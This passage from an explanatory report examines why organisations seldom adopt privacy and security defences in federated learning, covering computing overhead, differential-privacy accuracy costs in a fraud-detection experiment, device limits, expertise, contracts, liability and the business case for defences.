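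Companies can also hide updates without homomorphic encryption. The masking protocol that Google first used avoids computing on encrypted data, and its designers calculated that it would less than double each client's traffic. A company that rejects all secure aggregation because of the 1,200% figure would also rule out methods with lower overhead.

Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) found smaller overheads in *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models*, a broader review of 160 medical studies of federated learning and related methods. They concluded that privacy techniques increase the demand for computing resources but rarely double development time. They also warned that slower predictions could be a bigger problem once a model is in use. But the studies reported these overheads too rarely and inconsistently for a reliable comparison, so a hospital preparing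 a budget would need to measure them on its own system.

### How much accuracy organisations lose

Federated training itself is usually only slightly less accurate than training on pooled data. Diniz and colleagues found that pooled training was more accurate in 78% of 1,089 comparisons, but when both approaches scored at least 0.80, it was typically ahead by only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the measure. Federated and similar methods were more accurate than training at a single site in 83% of 1,023 comparisons. Publication bias may make federated training look better than it is, since researchers are less likely to publish failed federations.

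Differential privacy can cost more. Roth and colleagues trained their fraud model for 100 rounds with different privacy budgets. To make the F1 scores easier to interpret, the table also shows what each would mean for 1,000 frauds if precision and recall were equal:

| Privacy budget (ε) | F1 score | Frauds caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.920 | 920 | 80 |
| 50 | 0.889 | 889 | 111 |
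| 10 | 0.879 | 879 | 121 |
| 1 | 0.791 | 791 | 209 |

A bank that chose an ε of 50 as a compromise would get practically no formal guarantee, yet it would still lose about three quarters as much accuracy as it would at an ε of 10. At an ε of 1, the bank would miss 129 more of every thousand frauds than it would without differential privacy.

Even the model with an ε of 1 scored well above the 0.643 that banks reached alone. The comparison is rough, because the local models trained for only 20 rounds and could not learn about frauds missing from their data. But it is closer to the choice a real bank faces than a comparison with a perfect shared model would be. If the law or its customers won't allow a bank to pool its data, it has to choose between a noisy shared model and a model trained only on its own data.

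The guarantee in this experiment also covers only individual transactions, not a customer's full set of transactions. Protecting the full set would require more noise or a limit on how many transactions the bank uses per customer.

The loss in accuracy can be small on easier tasks. Shi and colleagues report a breast cancer study with ten clients in which accuracy fell from 97.7% to 96.1% at an ε of 1.9. Buyers can't look up a standard figure for this loss, however. A small consortium would also need far too much noise to hide a member's whole contribution.

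### Weak machines and old equipment

Many devices have little computing power to spare for training, let alone for defences. Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that federated learning could reliably train only models with millions of parameters, especially on phones, where processors and memory had become the main bottleneck. Phones also run different software versions and drop out during training, so Google's engineers found federated learning across devices "often possible but seldom easy".

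Google can afford to solve these problems for millions of users. It has since moved training to its own trusted hardware, so phones only have to upload encrypted data. A manufacturer with a few thousand machines would have to spread similar engineering costs over far fewer devices, and might not want its data to leave the plant.

In *The Federation Strikes Back*, a survey of privacy attacks, defences and industrial uses, Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) point out that most deployed platforms weren't built for federated learning. Training competes with the device's normal work. Earlier systems avoided this by training at night, when devices were idle and plugged in, but that can bias the model. In a factory, machines that run around the clock might never take part, even though they produce the most data.

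Old equipment also limits the choice of defences. A machine can't prove which software it runs if its processor doesn't support attestation. A plant could put a newer computer between its machines and the coordinator to train the model and hold the certificate. This reduces the load on the machines, but the new computer needs maintenance and is a valuable target for attackers.

Hospitals have similar problems. Santos and Keane note that many health systems lack the local computing, secure networking and IT support that real federation requires. *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches* (2025), which covers 17 mental health studies, found that few tested their systems under realistic network conditions, over long periods or with clients joining and leaving. Many used small or simulated groups of clients and said little about delays, energy or bandwidth, which an IT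 department would need to know about before agreeing to run the software.

### Who has the skills

In 2022, *Barriers to the Practical Adoption of Federated Machine Learning in Cross-Company Collaborations* attributed the limited use of federated learning partly to a shortage of software libraries, cumbersome privacy pipelines and tools that were hard to adapt. Software has since improved, and some frameworks make secure aggregation easy to switch on. But someone still has to decide whether a consortium needs it, work out what it would disable and check whether it is working.

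That decision starts with a threat model, an explicit account of who might attack and how. In the UK Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Implementation challenges in privacy preserving federated learning* (2024), the Liverpool researchers Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong say that even a well-studied attack such as poisoning can have several threat models. A client may send noise by accident, only observe, or send anything it likes. A hospital that prepares for the wrong threat model may choose a defence that doesn't help.

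In the fraud experiment, Roth and colleagues assume that all participants are honest, and they suggest secure aggregation as a way to address that assumption. But secure aggregation protects against a curious coordinator, not a dishonest bank. If a team that includes FLARE's developers can make this mistake, a bank's own IT department could easily make it too.

Projects also need people who can work across professions. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* draws on three years of building a health data network with nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries. The project's problems included the burden of coordination, gaps between disciplines, and different interpretations of privacy and risk. A lawyer, a doctor and an engineer can all agree that a system should be "private" but mean different things by it. The engineer can't choose an ε until the three of them have settled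 whom the system should protect, and from whom.

### Certificates, contracts and liability

A nine-member consortium needs only about ten certificates, one for each member and one for the server, but each company's security team may have to approve the software, open a network connection, protect the private key and replace the certificate on time. In a system that waits for every member, the whole training run stops if one company replaces its certificate late.

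The evidence that certificates alone prevent projects is indirect. Certificates probably add to the coordination burden that the Nordic–Baltic project describes. That burden grows quickly if a factory treats each machine as a separate client, because 200 machines would need 200 certificates.

Contracts are probably a bigger obstacle. At Level 3 of Santos and Keane's scale, where real federation begins, institutions still need project-specific agreements, even though no patient records leave their sites. Members also need to know whether model updates count as personal data, a question that arose in the Swedish heart failure pilot.

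Liability for a bad update is even harder to assign. Suppose nine banks train a fraud model together, and one bank's faulty data cause the model to block thousands of legitimate payments at another. The second bank could blame the bank that sent the update, the coordinator that accepted it, the software supplier, or its own staff for releasing the model without enough testing. A contract can divide the loss among them in advance, but only if the members anticipated this case.

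Published projects rarely explain how they would handle such a dispute. Most of the 17 mental health studies discussed privacy only as a property of the algorithm, without saying who was accountable for updates, what the system logged or who would report a breach. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* found that just 16 of 38 studies explicitly discussed governance, even though the review included only studies that considered ethical issues.

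Secure aggregation can make liability harder to settle because it hides each bank's updates, which could be evidence of fault. The banks could keep encrypted copies that an investigator may open only with permission from several of them, but they would then have to protect those copies too. They could instead agree to share losses regardless of fault, which would remove the need for evidence but give each bank less reason to check its own data.

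### The missing business case

Müller assumes that companies will accept the effort of federated learning if they expect it to advance their AI work and produce measurable business value. A consortium can measure the value of the shared model by comparing it with each member's own model. A defence's value is much harder to measure because the losses it prevents never occur.

A defence is worth its annual cost C, on financial grounds alone, if

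p · r · L > C

where p is the chance of an attack in a year, L is the loss it would cause, and r is the share of that loss the defence would prevent. Suppose robust aggregation costs a consortium €100,000 a year in staff and computing, and would halve a loss of €2 million. It pays for itself only if the chance of an attack is above 10% a year.

Nobody has good figures for how likely a successful attack on a federated model is, since one could easily go unnoticed. How much a defence reduces that risk is also uncertain, because the estimates come from simulations in which adaptive attackers often beat the defence. A manager choosing between such a defence and a better backup system can therefore justify the backup system more easily.

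If a model leaks a patient's records, the patient bears much of the harm, but the hospital pays for the privacy protections. A hospital that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on them, unless the law or its partners make it responsible for the harm to patients as well.

### Unrealistic threats or unfinished protection

Researchers disagree about why defences go unused. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that many academic defences address attacks that are unlikely in practice, so companies reasonably leave them out. The problems raised in the 21 interviews differ from those studied in published research, which also fits this view.

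*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that researchers get more credit for breaking systems than for protecting them. One successful attack on one model can be enough for a paper, but a defence has to withstand many attacks without making the model much worse. Turning a defence into a product also takes engineering and maintenance that universities are poorly placed to provide.

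Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 among papers from security journals and conferences, while several leading AI conferences had more papers on defences than on attacks. In 15 other surveys the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1, but some of these focused on a particular type of attack and would naturally cite more attack papers.

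These numbers are only weak evidence for Zhang's explanation, because they cover AI security in general and 518 defence papers hardly suggest a shortage of ideas. Stronger evidence is that few platforms include robust aggregation, years after researchers published the best-known rules. But low demand could also explain this, if companies don't consider poisoning a serious threat.

The two sides also agree on some points. Zhang accepts that researchers often test attacks under conditions that favour the attacker, which makes the threats look worse than they are. Zhang also warns that companies may use defences without publishing them, so a lack of published defences doesn't prove that deployed systems are unprotected.

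Research papers can also understate the protections that deployments would use. Li and colleagues found clearly described privacy or security mechanisms in only 11 of 22 heart disease studies, and the cancer imaging studies did no better. But many of these studies simulated their federations. In a simulation on one computer, there is no outside coordinator who might inspect participants' updates, so leaving out secure aggregation is weak evidence of what a working hospital network would do.

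The two explanations account for different barriers:

| Barrier | Unrealistic threats | Unfinished protection |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems use defences against poisoning | Plausible for large phone fleets, less so for consortia | Plausible, since few platforms include them |
| Computing cost and weak devices | Doesn't explain it | Explains part, because better engineering can lower the cost |
| Lost accuracy | Doesn't explain it | Explains part, but some loss is mathematically unavoidable |
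| Scarce expertise | Explains little | Explains much of it |
| No measured benefit | Explains it if attacks are rare | Explains part, because few defences have results from daily use |
| Contracts and liability | Doesn't explain it | Explains little |

The argument that the threats are unrealistic is much stronger for poisoning than for privacy. A coordinator can read the updates that clients send it directly, without having to compromise thousands of phones. Companies may still have good reasons to leave out a privacy defence, such as a contract with a coordinator they trust, but they can't dismiss the threat as unrealistic.

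Organisations also leave out controls that are ready to use, so unfinished software can't be the whole explanation. Most platforms offer differential privacy, for example, but an operator may not know which ε to choose. An agreed limit on ε and someone qualified to apply it would help that operator more than a better algorithm.

Contracts and liability need a different explanation. Santos and Keane argue that the step from simulated to real federation depends largely on governance and networks, not algorithms. Their article is an opinion piece without new data, but the Nordic–Baltic project reached a similar conclusion from experience. Even with a perfect aggregation rule, nine hospitals would still have to agree on who may stop the training, who has to inform patients about a leak, and who pays when the model is wrong.
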